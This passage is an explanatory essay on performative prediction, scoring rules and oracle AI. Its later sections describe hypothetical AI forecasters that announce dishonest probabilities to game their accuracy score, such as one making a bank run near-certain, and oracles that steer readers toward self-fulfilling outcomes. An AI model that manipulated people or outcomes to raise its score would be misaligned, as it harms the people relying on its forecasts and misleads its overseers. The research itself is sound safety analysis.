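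Finding one stable model can be much harder than finding a mixture. Repeated halving works when the model is a single number. For models with many parameters, Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 result by Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is above 1. This means it belongs to a group of problems, including finding equilibria in games, that have no known efficient solution.

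The school has no reason to retrain once it has a stable mixture, but that mixture can still be badly wrong about individual pupils, just as the earlier mixture of 49.9% and 50.1% can.

### When the stable model is the worst one

The music website lost something by retraining, but retraining can do more damage than that. Consider again the anxious student whose chance of passing is 0.2 + 0.6p when his confidence is p. If he revises his confidence after each set of exams to match his pass rate, he approaches 50%, where he is perfectly calibrated. His expected Brier loss is

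0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p².

The loss is 0.2 if he is certain he will fail, 0.2 if he is certain he will pass, and 0.25 if his confidence is 50%. Updating on his results has led him to 50%, the confidence level with the highest loss.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that this can happen to any degree. In their example the outcome is z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Substituting the outcome into the loss gives

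PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

The stable model is θ = 0. If ε is greater than γ/(2β), the bracket is negative, so the risk is highest at 0 and falls in both directions. Retraining still converges to 0 if ε is below γ/β. Allowing larger values of θ can then make the gap between the stable and optimal models as large as you like. The earlier limit on their distance doesn't prevent this, because it grows with the range of θ.

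Retraining converges below γ/β. The performative risk is convex below half of that, under a further condition on how the records change between models, so it has no separate valleys where a search could get stuck. With the Brier loss and a rising straight-line map, the two thresholds are slopes of 1 and 0.5. The student's slope is 0.6, and the music website's is exactly 0.5, which is why its loss was a straight line.

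The conflict is not inevitable, and it is less likely when the forecast is of a quantity instead of a probability. In the earlier wheat example, the harvest price was 12 − 0.5P when the economist published a forecast of P. Suppose the weather adds random variation that doesn't depend on her forecast. Publishing 8 removes all the error she can control, so 8 is both stable and optimal. Miller and colleagues give a similar example of forecasting an election margin, where predicting a landslide keeps voters at home. For some problems of this kind, the performative risk is convex however strongly people react.

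A bank or website that wants the optimal model has to find out how people would react to models it isn't using. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution map and then choosing the best model for it. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, analyse a more direct method, which deploys two slightly different models at once. The music website could publish 0.55 for half its songs and 0.65 for the others. The losses would be 0.245 and 0.235, so the website would raise its score, and if it kept repeating the test, the score would eventually reach 1.

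At that point it has lowered its loss by creating more hits, not just by predicting them. As with the hospital's model, a low loss also doesn't mean that people are better off.

### How much can one company change?

All these results depend on the distribution map, which nobody knows in practice. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected one from the real world. To collect one, a firm would have to deploy many models and record what happened after each, and it would still know nothing about the models it hadn't tried. It also couldn't reuse the results after changing the type of model, because the parameters would then mean something different. In lending or education, such trials could be expensive or unethical. Researchers therefore usually take a real dataset and add a formula for how people react, so their experiments test the algorithms but not whether people react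 as the formula assumes.

A less demanding approach is to ask how much a firm could change people's behaviour if it wanted to. *Performative Power* (2022) defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that it could cause by altering its algorithm. In symbols, this is

P = max over a of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), zₐ(u))],

where z(u) is person u's data now, zₐ(u) is what they would be if the firm took action a, and dist measures the difference. If the music website now publishes 0.6, it could cut the share of hits by 30 points by publishing 0, or raise it by 20 points by publishing 1. Measured by the share of hits, its power is 0.3.

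Since performative power is a maximum, the measured effect of any one available action is a lower limit on it, which a researcher can find without knowing the whole map. *Performative Power* uses a 2015 study by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, who estimated how an advertisement's position on a page of search results affects clicks. An advertisement in the second position received about 2.3 clicks per hundred appearances. Moving it to the first position added 0.48 clicks per hundred, an increase of 21%. The search company's power over these clicks is therefore at least 0.0048 clicks per appearance.

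That study was observational, and a search engine tends to put the best results first, which people would be more likely to click on anyway. In 2024 Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Hardt measured the power of online search with an experiment instead. Participants installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results in the background, and the researchers compared the clicks under different arrangements.

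Position effects like these can make a ranking partly self-fulfilling. If a company trained its ranking model on clicks without allowing for position, the model would overrate whatever the company had already put at the top. But a 21% increase is far too small to make just any advertisement successful, and it doesn't measure how strongly people react to other kinds of prediction.

### Learning from people the model has changed

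So far we have assumed that the firm sees records from everyone its model affects. More often, it tries a model on a small group before releasing it widely. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, studied what the firm can conclude if the group, the wider population, or both react to the predictions.

They proved limits on how much worse a model can do in the population than in the sample. These limits weaken as more people in the sample change in response to predictions, which creates a trade-off. A job centre that sends more people to training courses may help more of them, but its records become a less reliable guide to people it hasn't yet met.

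In the worst case, the sample and the population react to a model's predictions in opposite ways. Suppose a navigation company tests an app on drivers in San Francisco, who trust it and behave as it predicts. The company then releases the app to the rest of the Bay Area, where drivers do the opposite. The model would predict poorly there despite its excellent test results.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrated their limits with German labour-market records. They took 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012 and considered a model that predicts who will stay unemployed, which a job centre might use to assign training. Within 14 days, the records of 1,816 people, or 3%, had changed. From this they calculated, with 95% confidence, that the model's average loss in the population would exceed its loss in the sample by at most 0.3. They used logarithmic loss, which is 0.69 for a model that always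 predicts 50%, so 0.3 is a wide margin. Almost all of it, 0.29, came from the 3% whose records had changed.

The limit allows for the most harmful reaction that the researchers' assumptions permit, so the model wasn't necessarily that much worse. Records of past predictions are usually unavailable, so the researchers couldn't tell which of the 1,816 changes a prediction had caused, and they call the exercise a "mere illustration".

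They simulated the training for a second group of 41,585 people, assigning it to between 1% and 50% of the group, starting with those at highest risk. They assumed that everyone who got the training found a job. The more people the simulated job centre trained, the weaker the guarantee about its model became. The guarantee depends on how many people's records could change, so it matters less than it seems that real training courses don't work for everyone.

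They advise releasing the model trained before anyone had reacted, and using the later records only to estimate how many people will react. That gives the strongest guarantee when the firm doesn't know how people will react, but it isn't always the most accurate choice. If the music website kept its first retrained score of 0.3, 45% of the songs would become hits, so the score would be 15 points too low. Retraining once more would cut the error to 7.5 points. The advice makes more sense when the test group may react differently from everyone else.

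### When the world changes too

In the original framework, the data depend only on the model that is currently in use. Real data also change for other reasons, such as a recession or a new law. Lee and Zrnic therefore mix the two sources of change. In round k, the records come from

(1 − α)D(θ) + αPₖ,

where Pₖ is a distribution that the model doesn't affect and α is its share of the total.

The unaffected part can help retraining converge. Suppose that on one day in five the weather alone decides whether the road jams, with an even chance either way, and that drivers react as before on the other four. The chance of a jam is now 0.8(1 − t) + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9 − 0.8t. Starting from 0, the app's next forecasts are 90%, 18%, 76%, 30% and 66%, and they swing less and less as they approach 50%. In general, retraining on a fixed mixture converges if ε is below γ/((1 − α)β), which is easier to satisfy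 than the original condition.

But the unaffected part can also change. If the weather worsens so that it always causes a jam on its days, the stable forecast rises from 50% to about 56%, and the app has to catch up. Lee and Zrnic measure how far retraining falls behind by adding up, over all rounds, the retrained model's loss minus the loss of the model that is stable in that round. They prove that this total is at most a constant times the sum of the initial distance from the stable model and the total distance the stable model moves.

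A test of this used credit records from 30,000 people and a formula for how borrowers would adjust their features to get better scores. When the borrowers who didn't react to the model changed at random in every round, retraining did worse the larger their share was. When they stayed the same, retraining did better the larger their share was, and best when nobody reacted to the model.

But this measure treats the stable model as the target, which may be the wrong target. By this standard, the music website does perfectly if it publishes 0.6 in every round, even though publishing 1 would lower its loss.

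Kehrenberg and colleagues note that drivers may adjust to a new app within hours, while borrowers can take years to learn how a bank's model works. A bank that retrains in the meantime learns from borrowers who have only partly reacted to its current model. Researchers call such cases *stateful*, because the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model.

Slow reactions can prevent oscillation. Suppose the share of days with jams is q, the app publishes q, and a full reaction from drivers would change the share to 1 − q. If drivers get only halfway towards that reaction before the next retraining, the new share is halfway between q and 1 − q, which is 50% whatever q was. The app then settles after one round, whereas it alternated for ever when drivers reacted at once.

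## What does an accuracy score reward when the forecaster can influence the outcome?

Retraining led the music website to an honest score of 60% because each new score was fitted only to songs that had already succeeded or failed. But a forecaster who knows the response map in advance can often get a lower loss by giving a dishonest score.

Take the newspaper whose AI system publishes the chance of a bank run. Suppose the owner judges the system by its Brier loss, and the system knows how readers will react to each figure. Its expected loss is the squared error of the announcement plus the uncertainty of the outcome:

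| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance | Squared error | Uncertainty | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.007 | 0.074 | 0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

The system minimizes its forecasting loss by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is 5.4 percentage points too high, and it makes a run nearly inevitable. If newspapers in a hundred towns did the same, about 95 banks would suffer runs, compared with 10 if they had all honestly announced 10%. An owner who looked only at the forecasting loss would think the forecasts had improved.

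As with the music website's score, a forecaster who influences the outcome can lower her loss by pushing the outcome's probability towards 0 or 1, where it is easier to predict, even if her forecast becomes less accurate. Raising the announcement from 90% to 100% adds 0.003 of error but removes 0.039 of uncertainty.

The theory of proper scoring rules was developed for events that the forecaster cannot influence. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that John McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, dropped that assumption in a model of yes-or-no forecasts and found that proper rules can give experts a reason to manipulate the world.

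### Why other proper rules have the same problem

Suppose a forecaster announces r when the real chance is q. Her expected loss is q times her loss if the event happens, plus (1 − q) times her loss if it doesn't. For any fixed r, this is a straight line in q. A rule is strictly proper if, at every q, the line for the honest report, r = q, is lower than all the others. The expected loss from honest reporting therefore follows the lower edge of these lines, which is always concave.

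Under the Brier loss, a forecaster who announces the correct probability q has an expected loss of q(1 − q), which is highest at 50%. Other strictly proper scoring rules give curves of different shapes, but the expected loss is always lowest at 0, at 1, or at both. A forecaster who could make any probability true by announcing it would therefore always do best by announcing 0 or 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues used this to prove that honesty can fail to pay even when only one forecast is honest. Suppose first that f(p) = p, so that every forecast comes true. Announcing 60% then costs 0.24 and announcing 90% costs 0.09. Now tilt the map slightly around 60%, so that

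f(p) = 0.6 + 0.95(p − 0.6).

Only a forecast of 60% is now self-consistent. But announcing 90% makes the chance 88.5%, and the loss is about 0.10, still far below the 0.24 from announcing 60%. The same construction works for every strictly proper rule and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

A run on the bank is still likely under the logarithmic loss, which developers use to train language models. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so a wrong forecast of 100% gets an infinite loss. The newspaper's system would do best by announcing about a 97% chance of a run instead of certainty, which would make the actual chance about 94%.

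### How inaccurate is the best-scoring forecast?

As the announced p rises, the expected Brier loss changes at the rate

2(p − f(p)) + (1 − 2p)f′(p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response map. The term 2(p − f(p)) comes from the error in the announcement, and the rest comes from the announcement's effect on the outcome. At a fixed point the error is zero. An honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore be the best one only if the map is flat there or the forecast is 50%. At the bank's 10% fixed point the rate is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32, so the system can lower its loss by announcing a little less than 10%.

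Oesterheld and colleagues proved more generally that if the map from forecasts to outcome probabilities is drawn at random, then with probability 1, no forecast that gives every outcome some chance is both honest and optimal. Their proof assumes that the map and the scoring rule are smooth, and that the random draw doesn't favour any particular value or slope.

Those conditions exclude some common cases. The comet's map is flat, so honesty is optimal there. Maps with cut-offs can also be flat on either side of the jump. On their poster, Boeken and colleagues give an example in which the chance is 25% if the forecast is below 50%, and 80% otherwise. The best forecast is 80%, which is honest. A forecast of 25% would be equally honest, but the forecaster has a reason to prefer 80%.

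The size of the error matters more than whether it is exactly zero. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the rate of change must be zero there, which gives

p − f(p) = (p − ½)f′(p).

So the error equals the slope of the map times the forecast's distance from 50%, and is at most half the slope. Suppose the slope is 0.15, as in the age-guessing experiment, and the only honest forecast is 80%. The best-scoring forecast is then about 86%, which makes the chance about 81%. A forecaster with this little influence has a reason to exaggerate, but only by about 5 points.

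For other smooth rules, let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast p, with higher scores better. The limit that Oesterheld and colleagues proved, written for a single probability, is

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p).

The slope G′ measures how much the forecaster gains by making the outcome more predictable, and the curvature G″ measures how quickly the penalty for misreporting grows. With the logarithmic rule, the error is at most about 0.22 times the slope of the map. This is less than half the limit for the Brier loss.

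However, a forecaster can have a small error and still greatly influence the outcome. In another of their examples, the only self-consistent forecast is 80%, but the map has a slope of 0.97 below that point. Announcing 0% makes the chance 2.4%, for a loss of 0.024, while announcing 80% gives a loss of 0.16. The 0% forecast is off by only 2.4 points, yet it makes the event almost 78 points less likely than the 80% forecast would. If the event is a bank run, this helps the depositors, but the forecaster would get the same score for making a good outcome just as unlikely.

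To see how large the errors become with more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random maps with five outcomes each. Announcing one outcome as certain led to a randomly drawn set of probabilities, and spreading the forecast over several outcomes led to an average of those sets, weighted by the announced probabilities. They abandoned 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, which left 948.

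On average, the best-scoring forecast was a distance of 0.100 from the probabilities it produced and 0.152 from the self-consistent forecast. Overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by the same amount gives a distance of about 0.1. The median error was 0.076. Error size correlated with the steepness of the map (0.31) and somewhat more strongly with how far the self-consistent forecast was from giving all five outcomes equal chances (0.41).

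These toy maps give the forecaster a great deal of influence. The reported averages imply a typical steepness of about 0.56, compared with slopes of 0.06 and 0.15 in the experiments on test-takers. Real reactions may not be linear either. So the 0.100 figure shows that sizeable errors are possible, but it doesn't estimate how large real forecasters' errors would be.

### Can a better rule make honesty pay?

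The limit on the error suggests choosing a rule for which G′/G″ is small everywhere. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues do this with an exponential curve. If G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, then G′/G″ is 1/K, and the error is at most the slope of the map divided by K. The forecaster's score is

e^(Kp)(1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens, and e^(Kp)(1/K − p) if it doesn't.

With K = 100, the newspaper's system would announce a 91.5% chance of a run, and the actual chance would be 90.9%. The forecast would be nearly accurate but terrible for the bank. The system would choose it because this scoring rule gives higher scores for high probabilities. Under the mirror image of this rule, the system would forecast a chance near 10%.

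The exponential rule also makes accuracy far more important at some probabilities than at others. The penalty for a small misreport is proportional to e^(Kp), so with K = 100 it is about 17 million times larger at a probability of 2/3 than at 1/2. If an error cost a human expert one cent at 1/2, the same error would cost her about $170,000 at 2/3. An AI model trained with this rule might learn very little about probabilities near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any rule that guarantees very small errors must have stakes that vary exponentially.

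With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all maps of a given steepness. A forecast is a point in a triangle, and the honest scores form a curved surface above it. Contour lines on this surface join forecasts with equal honest scores. Every rule has some stretch of contour that is nearly straight, and a small misreport along it by itself barely lowers the forecaster's score. If people react to this misreport in a way that moves the real probabilities toward a higher honest score, the forecaster gains by making it. With two outcomes, forecasts lie on a line, so she has no contour to move along.

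For gentle maps, the error that the proof shows to be unavoidable is only about 0.013 times the steepness. The theorem therefore rules out near-perfect honesty for three outcomes, but it allows forecasts that are accurate enough for most purposes.

### When the forecast guides a decision

Some forecasts affect the outcome only through a decision. The school's forecast changed a pupil's chance of failing only by determining whether he got a tutor. No single forecast could be correct, but the school could publish two conditional ones: 90% without a tutor and 10% with one. Both are correct whatever the school decides. The UN's climate panel does the same when it forecasts temperatures for different levels of pollution.

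Boeken and colleagues worked out when this method is guaranteed to succeed if you know only which things affect which. The forecast may influence the outcome only through the decision, and no hidden factor may influence both the decision and the outcome. The method doesn't help with the bank run because the depositors' reaction is itself the outcome.

Even when correct conditional forecasts exist, an accuracy score may not reward them. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that an expert can gain by steering a decision-maker towards the more predictable option. In a version of their example adapted by Boeken and colleagues, project A has a 50% chance of success, project B has a 25% chance, and a company picks whichever has the higher forecast. If the expert is honest, the company picks A and her expected Brier loss is 0.25. If she says 20% for A and 25% for B, the company picks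 B and her expected loss falls to 0.19.

The company has picked the worse project, but her forecast for B was exactly right, and nobody will test her forecast for A. Over many such decisions, her record would be perfectly calibrated. Checking past forecasts can't reveal this problem, although it would have exposed the one with the newspaper announcing certain runs.

Markets can have the same problem. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that a company run one prediction market for each option, then cancel the bets on the options it didn't take. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) imagine a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays each trader for improving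 on the previous forecast.

If the last trader is honest, the company invests in wind and she gets nothing, because she didn't improve the forecast for wind. If she gives her real estimate for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which she thinks is the worse investment. She expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

She has unusual power because she trades last. In a model of an ordinary prediction market, Oesterheld and colleagues found that if each trader has little weight, the market settles close to a self-consistent forecast. No trader can then gain much by moving the outcome.

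Experts who make conditional forecasts may even have a reason to misreport the forecast that will be tested. Suppose a hospital uses a new drug whenever the forecast recovery rate with it is at least 20%. Actually, 10% of patients would recover with the drug and 50% without it. If a forecaster honestly reports 10%, the hospital doesn't use the drug, and her loss is 0.25. If she reports 20%, the hospital uses the drug, 10% of patients recover, and her loss is 0.10.

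Boeken and colleagues generalized this into an impossibility theorem. Apart from trivial rules, such as a flat fee, no ordinary scoring rule rewards correct conditional forecasts under every way of turning forecasts into decisions. For any nontrivial rule, one can construct a decision-maker who takes the unpredictable option when the forecast is correct and the predictable one when it is wrong in a particular way. But real decision-makers don't usually choose this way, and a client who knows how she will decide can design her payments to suit.

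### Paying for results, or only for error

One solution is to pay the expert according to how well the decision turns out. If the company pays her for each successful project, she wants it to pick A, as its owners do. The hospital that withheld radiotherapy could likewise have judged its model by the number of patients who survived, which fell even as the model's accuracy rose.

Payment by results doesn't make the forecasts accurate, though. An expert who says 90% for A and 0% for B leads the company to the same choice as an honest expert, and earns the same. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a bonus for accuracy on the chosen option, small enough that the expert never gains by steering the company to a worse option.

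Suppose a success earns 1 point, and the accuracy bonus is 0.2 × (1 − Brier loss). If the expert recommends A and honestly reports its 50% chance of success, she expects 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65 points. If she steers the company to B, she expects 0.41. If she recommends A but exaggerates its chance to 60%, she expects 0.648, so she does best by reporting A's chance honestly.

To set the bonus, the company has to know roughly how much better its best option is, and it has to know this before hearing the forecasts. When two options are close, as solar and wind are in the example, the bonus has to be tiny. The expert's forecasts for the options the company rejects remain untested. If the company only wants to know what to do, Chen and colleagues show that it can instead ask the expert for a recommendation and pay according to the result. This works if the company wants the highest expected value,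 and it also works for many other preferences.

To get honest forecasts for every option, the company must give each option some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues proved that otherwise honesty can't be the expert's only best choice. The company could, for instance, follow the forecasts nine times in ten and pick the other project the rest of the time. It would then divide the expert's loss by the probability it had of choosing that project, so a loss on the less likely project would count ten times over.

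With this weighting, the expert's expected loss is the sum of her expected losses on both projects, regardless of how her forecasts affect the decision. If she reports honestly, her expected loss is 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44. Claiming 20% for A raises it to 0.53, because the company will sometimes pick A and see the result.

But the company must sometimes ignore good advice. If it picks B one time in ten, it loses about 2.5 successes in every hundred decisions. It would lose fewer by picking B one time in a hundred, but the expert's pay would then depend heavily on rare events, each weighted by 100. In a hospital, the policy would mean occasionally giving patients a treatment that their doctors think is worse, although it would also provide the evidence that was missing when doctors never used ECMO on certain patients. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to avoid randomizing by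 making several forecasters compete.

None of these methods helps the newspaper, because no single decision-maker uses its forecast to decide whether the run happens. Boeken and colleagues have another method that does apply there. It penalizes the forecaster for her error but not for the uncertainty of the outcome. The owner can't observe the error in one forecast, but he can estimate it from several similar cases.

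Suppose newspapers in two similar towns publish the same forecast p, and the towns' banks don't affect each other. Let y₁ and y₂ be 1 for a run and 0 for no run. The forecaster's penalty is

(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p).

Because the two outcomes are independent, the average penalty is exactly (f(p) − p)², with no term for uncertainty. If the newspapers announce that runs are certain, the penalty is 1 when both banks avoid a run and 0 otherwise. Both avoid a run with probability 0.054², so the average penalty is about 0.003. If the newspapers announce 10%, the average penalty is zero.

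For n towns with the same forecast, where a share s of the banks suffer runs, the formula becomes

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

This scoring method gives the right incentive even when n is 2, although individual penalties then vary a great deal. It won't work for a pollster forecasting a single election. Outcomes also stop being independent if a bank run in one town frightens depositors in the next. The average penalty is zero for each of the bank's three honest forecasts, so a system judged this way would have no reason to prefer 10% to 90%.

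## Can a predictive AI be built that does not steer its readers?

The newspaper's system announced that a bank run was certain because it predicted how readers would react and picked the figure with the best score. A developer might build such a system without meaning to. This possibility matters most for *oracle AI*, a proposal to make very capable AI systems safer by only letting them answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in 2012. An oracle can't move money or send emails, but it can still affect events because people act on its answers.

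In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein give the example of a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it forecasts a rise, people buy and prices rise. If it forecasts a fall, people sell and prices fall. Either forecast would be right, so the oracle can't choose between them just by predicting a fixed future. An oracle selected for accuracy may favour whichever future is easier to predict. Hudson and Treutlein's extreme version of this worry is that the most predictable futures may be ones in which everybody is dead, because human life is chaotic.

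An oracle can bring about a future by predicting it only if the people who hear the prediction act as it says they will. Someone who hears that her plan will ruin her usually drops the plan, so the forecast turns out wrong. Hudson and Treutlein therefore expect self-consistent answers to look fairly good to the people who hear them. Bank runs are an exception. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw their money does better by withdrawing hers, even though they would all be better off if nobody did.

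### How far can a self-confirming answer lead?

Armstrong argues in *Predicting perverse donors* that the only correct forecast may be arbitrarily far from what would have happened without a forecast. A donor has written your charity a cheque for £1,000,000, but first asks you to predict the gift. He then tears up the cheque and gives £1 less than you predicted, or nothing if you predicted zero. Regardless of the original cheque, the only accurate prediction is zero, so an accurate forecaster gets you nothing. If he instead gives £1 more than you predict, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000, again regardless of the original cheque.

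The result depends on a donor who follows the forecast pound for pound. Suppose instead that he intends to give D, moves a fraction s of the way from D towards your forecast P, and then subtracts £1. The gift is

f(P) = D + s(P − D) − 1,

and the self-consistent forecast is D − 1/(1 − s). If s is 0.15, like the slope in the age-guessing experiment, the correct forecast is only £1.18 below what he intended. If s is 0.99, it is £100 below. Only as s approaches 1 does the gap grow without limit.

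Armstrong accepts that real donors don't behave like this. He is more worried about forecasts that give people a new idea. In his example, the owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year asks an AI system to predict next year's profit, and it predicts zero. She concludes that some disaster is coming, so she closes the company, and the profit is zero. If the system had predicted $10 million, she might have searched her projects for the one gamble that could earn that much and put all her money into it. A startling forecast can have this effect even though a small change in a forecast can't, so measurements of how people react to ordinary forecasts don't rule it out.

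Armstrong adds a stranger case, in which the predicted profit is £192,116,518,914.20. Split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, the digits spell SUPERINT when each number is replaced by the letter at that position in the alphabet. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then earns her exactly that sum. A system seems unlikely to find this answer by accident. He thinks it is more likely to improve gradually, by learning from many ordinary forecasts which answers people tend to make true.

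### Would training produce such a system?

Abram Demski explored this question in a 2019 story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about an AI system whose only job is to predict. Much of the debate that followed was about how such a system would learn.

Developers usually train a model by gradient descent, which means calculating which small change to its parameters would have lowered its loss, making that change, and repeating the process. If the training data are historical, the model's forecasts can't affect them. Even with new events, the usual calculation treats each outcome as something that would have happened anyway. For the Brier loss, the average push on a forecast p is then proportional to

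2(p − f(p)),

which is zero when the forecast is self-consistent. The calculation leaves out the other term from the previous section, (1 − 2p)f′(p), which rewards a forecaster for making the outcome more predictable. At a forecast of 100% for the bank run, the usual calculation lowers the forecast, because only 94.6% of the banks suffer runs. A calculation that included the forecast's influence would keep it at 100%.

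John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, also doubted that a trained system would look for self-fulfilling answers by itself. He imagines a stock analyst who expects a share to still be overpriced next month. Before publishing, she realises that her column will make investors sell, which would make it wrong. She then has to look for a column that would stay true once people had read it. Maxwell argues that ordinary prediction doesn't include this search. The system's model of the world might include a machine called Predict-O-Matic, but the system would treat that machine like any other object. It also couldn't use its own answer as evidence, because it wouldn't have produced the answer yet.

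Evan Hubinger replied that training favours simple models. A system that predicts a world containing itself would have to both make predictions and model how it makes them. Using the same machinery for both would be simpler, and the system would then in effect recognise itself. Maxwell answered that a system can easily predict its own behaviour without recognising it as its own.

The commenter Bunthut pointed out that a rough self-image might be enough for a system to make self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose the system has learned only that the answers from "the metal box on your desk" always come true. To predict an event that depends on the box, it could work out which answers would come true if the box gave them, and then give one of those. It would not need to simulate its own workings or know that it is the box.

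Lukas Finnveden thought that he and Maxwell were imagining different kinds of training. If the developers collect all the outcomes before training, the system can't improve its score by influencing them. But if they let it make live forecasts and keep whatever changes improve its score, they will favour changes that lead it to influence outcomes in ways that raise the score. Maxwell agreed that this would be closer to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions, and said it wasn't the design he meant. The distinction resolves much of their dispute, but Finnveden warned that developers could train a system this way while believing that they were only fitting it to data.

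A company can easily reward influence by mistake when it chooses between finished models. Suppose it has three models for forecasting bank runs, which announce 10%, 90% and 100%. It tries each in a hundred towns and keeps the one with the lowest Brier loss. The losses are 0.090, 0.090 and 0.054, so it keeps the model that announces 100%. This choice rewards influence even though the company trained each model with outcomes treated as fixed. *Joint Scoring Rules* notes that competition between firms could have the same effect if customers buy the forecasts with the best record.

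When asked a question, a system might also search through possible answers and pick the one with the best expected score. Hudson and Treutlein compare two rules that a model might learn, which are to report its real probabilities or to report whatever will score best. With a proper scoring rule, both give the same answers until people start to act on the forecasts, so historical data can't show which rule a model has learned. If forecasts of 80% and 30% would both be self-consistent, the first rule gives no basis for choosing between them, while the second selects 80% because its expected Brier loss is 0.16 instead of 0.21.

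Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect the honest rule, because a model that maximizes its score has to calculate the probabilities anyway and then do further computation. That is a reasonable guess about which rule is simpler, but training on historical data does nothing to enforce the honest one.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle* removes the reward for influencing readers. After the oracle writes down an answer, a random device either releases it or, perhaps one time in a hundred, seals it until the event is over. People read and use the released answers, but the developers score and update the oracle only on the sealed ones.

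Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of a run when no forecast appears. The oracle scores best on average by answering 30%. Predicting a run with certainty would not raise its score, because the oracle is scored only when nobody sees its answer. The design also removes the problem of several correct answers, because the probability of a run has a single value when the answer stays sealed.

But people do read the answer, and that can change the outcome. On the bank's response map, publishing 30% makes the actual chance 24.6%. The oracle's 30% is correct for what would have happened without the prediction, but 5.4 points too high for what will happen. This may be what people want from a warning. If an oracle predicts that a dam will fail and engineers repair it, the oracle isn't penalized, because its prediction was about the unrepaired dam. Someone who wants to know whether the repaired dam will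 hold needs to ask a separate question.

The method is also slow, since the developers learn from only one answer in a hundred. Hudson and Treutlein also point out that people who don't get an answer to an important question will probably ask it again in different words. If they read the second answer and act on it, the oracle has influenced the event used to score the sealed answer.

Other oracles can cause the same problem. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each build a counterfactual oracle and ask it about the price of semiconductors. When one company seals its oracle's answer, people can still read the other company's, so each oracle learns to predict a world that the other has influenced.

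In the bank example, suppose two newspapers each have a counterfactual oracle, and each seals its own answers one time in a hundred, independently of the other. When one paper's answer is sealed, readers nearly always see the other paper's figure and react to it as before. So each oracle learns to predict the chance of a run that the other's figure produces. If both start at 50%, their answers drift down to about 10%. If both start at 70%, they drift up to about 88%. Neither pair settles at 30%, the answer the design was supposed to give. The same thing happened when a single newspaper kept correcting its own forecast. The newspapers could avoid this by sealing both answers at the same time, but they would need an agreement with everyone else who publishes forecasts.

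A developer could instead ask what would happen if the oracle didn't exist. People would still want an answer, so they might build another oracle, and the prediction would have to include the second oracle's effects. The developer could avoid this by asking about a world where nobody can build an oracle. But Hudson and Treutlein note that such a world is very different from ours, and that nobody knows how to train a system to predict it, since its events never actually happen.

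The design also assumes that the oracle treats each question separately, a property researchers call *myopia*. An oracle that instead maximizes its total score over many years could use the answers people read to bring about easier questions. Those answers earn no score themselves, but they can change the world in which later sealed answers are scored. Hudson and Treutlein think it plausible that ordinary training produces myopic oracles, but they say current methods can't guarantee this or test for it.

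### Treating the outcome as fixed

A simpler approach lets people read every forecast but never rewards the model for influence during training. The developers record a forecast, wait for the outcome, and update the model as if that outcome would have happened regardless of the forecast. They must also avoid choosing between models by their scores on events the models affected. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, the model can learn from every event.

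As with the newspaper that kept correcting its forecast, this kind of training leads to a forecast of 10% or 90%, depending on where it starts, rather than 100%. The result is performatively stable, so its loss may be higher than necessary. A developer worried about manipulation may accept the higher loss. But nothing in the process favors the forecast that saves more banks, and small accidents early in training can determine which forecast it reaches.

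Forecasts can also drift towards self-fulfilling answers when nobody intends it and the system gets no reward for influence. In his reply to Maxwell, Demski imagines a man who often asks the system what he is going to do and tends to do whatever it predicts. This makes him a little more predictable, so the system learns the pattern and predicts it more firmly, which makes him more predictable still.

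Vanessa Kosoy gave an example in the same discussion. A system predicts either A or B each time, choosing at random in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. A happens 99% of the time when the system predicts it, and B always happens when the system predicts it. The system doesn't know that its predictions affect the outcome, and assumes that A has a fixed chance of happening. If it predicts A half the time, A happens 49.5% of the time, so it slightly lowers its estimate. It then predicts A less often, which makes A slightly rarer. Kosoy sketched a proof that the system ends up always predicting B.

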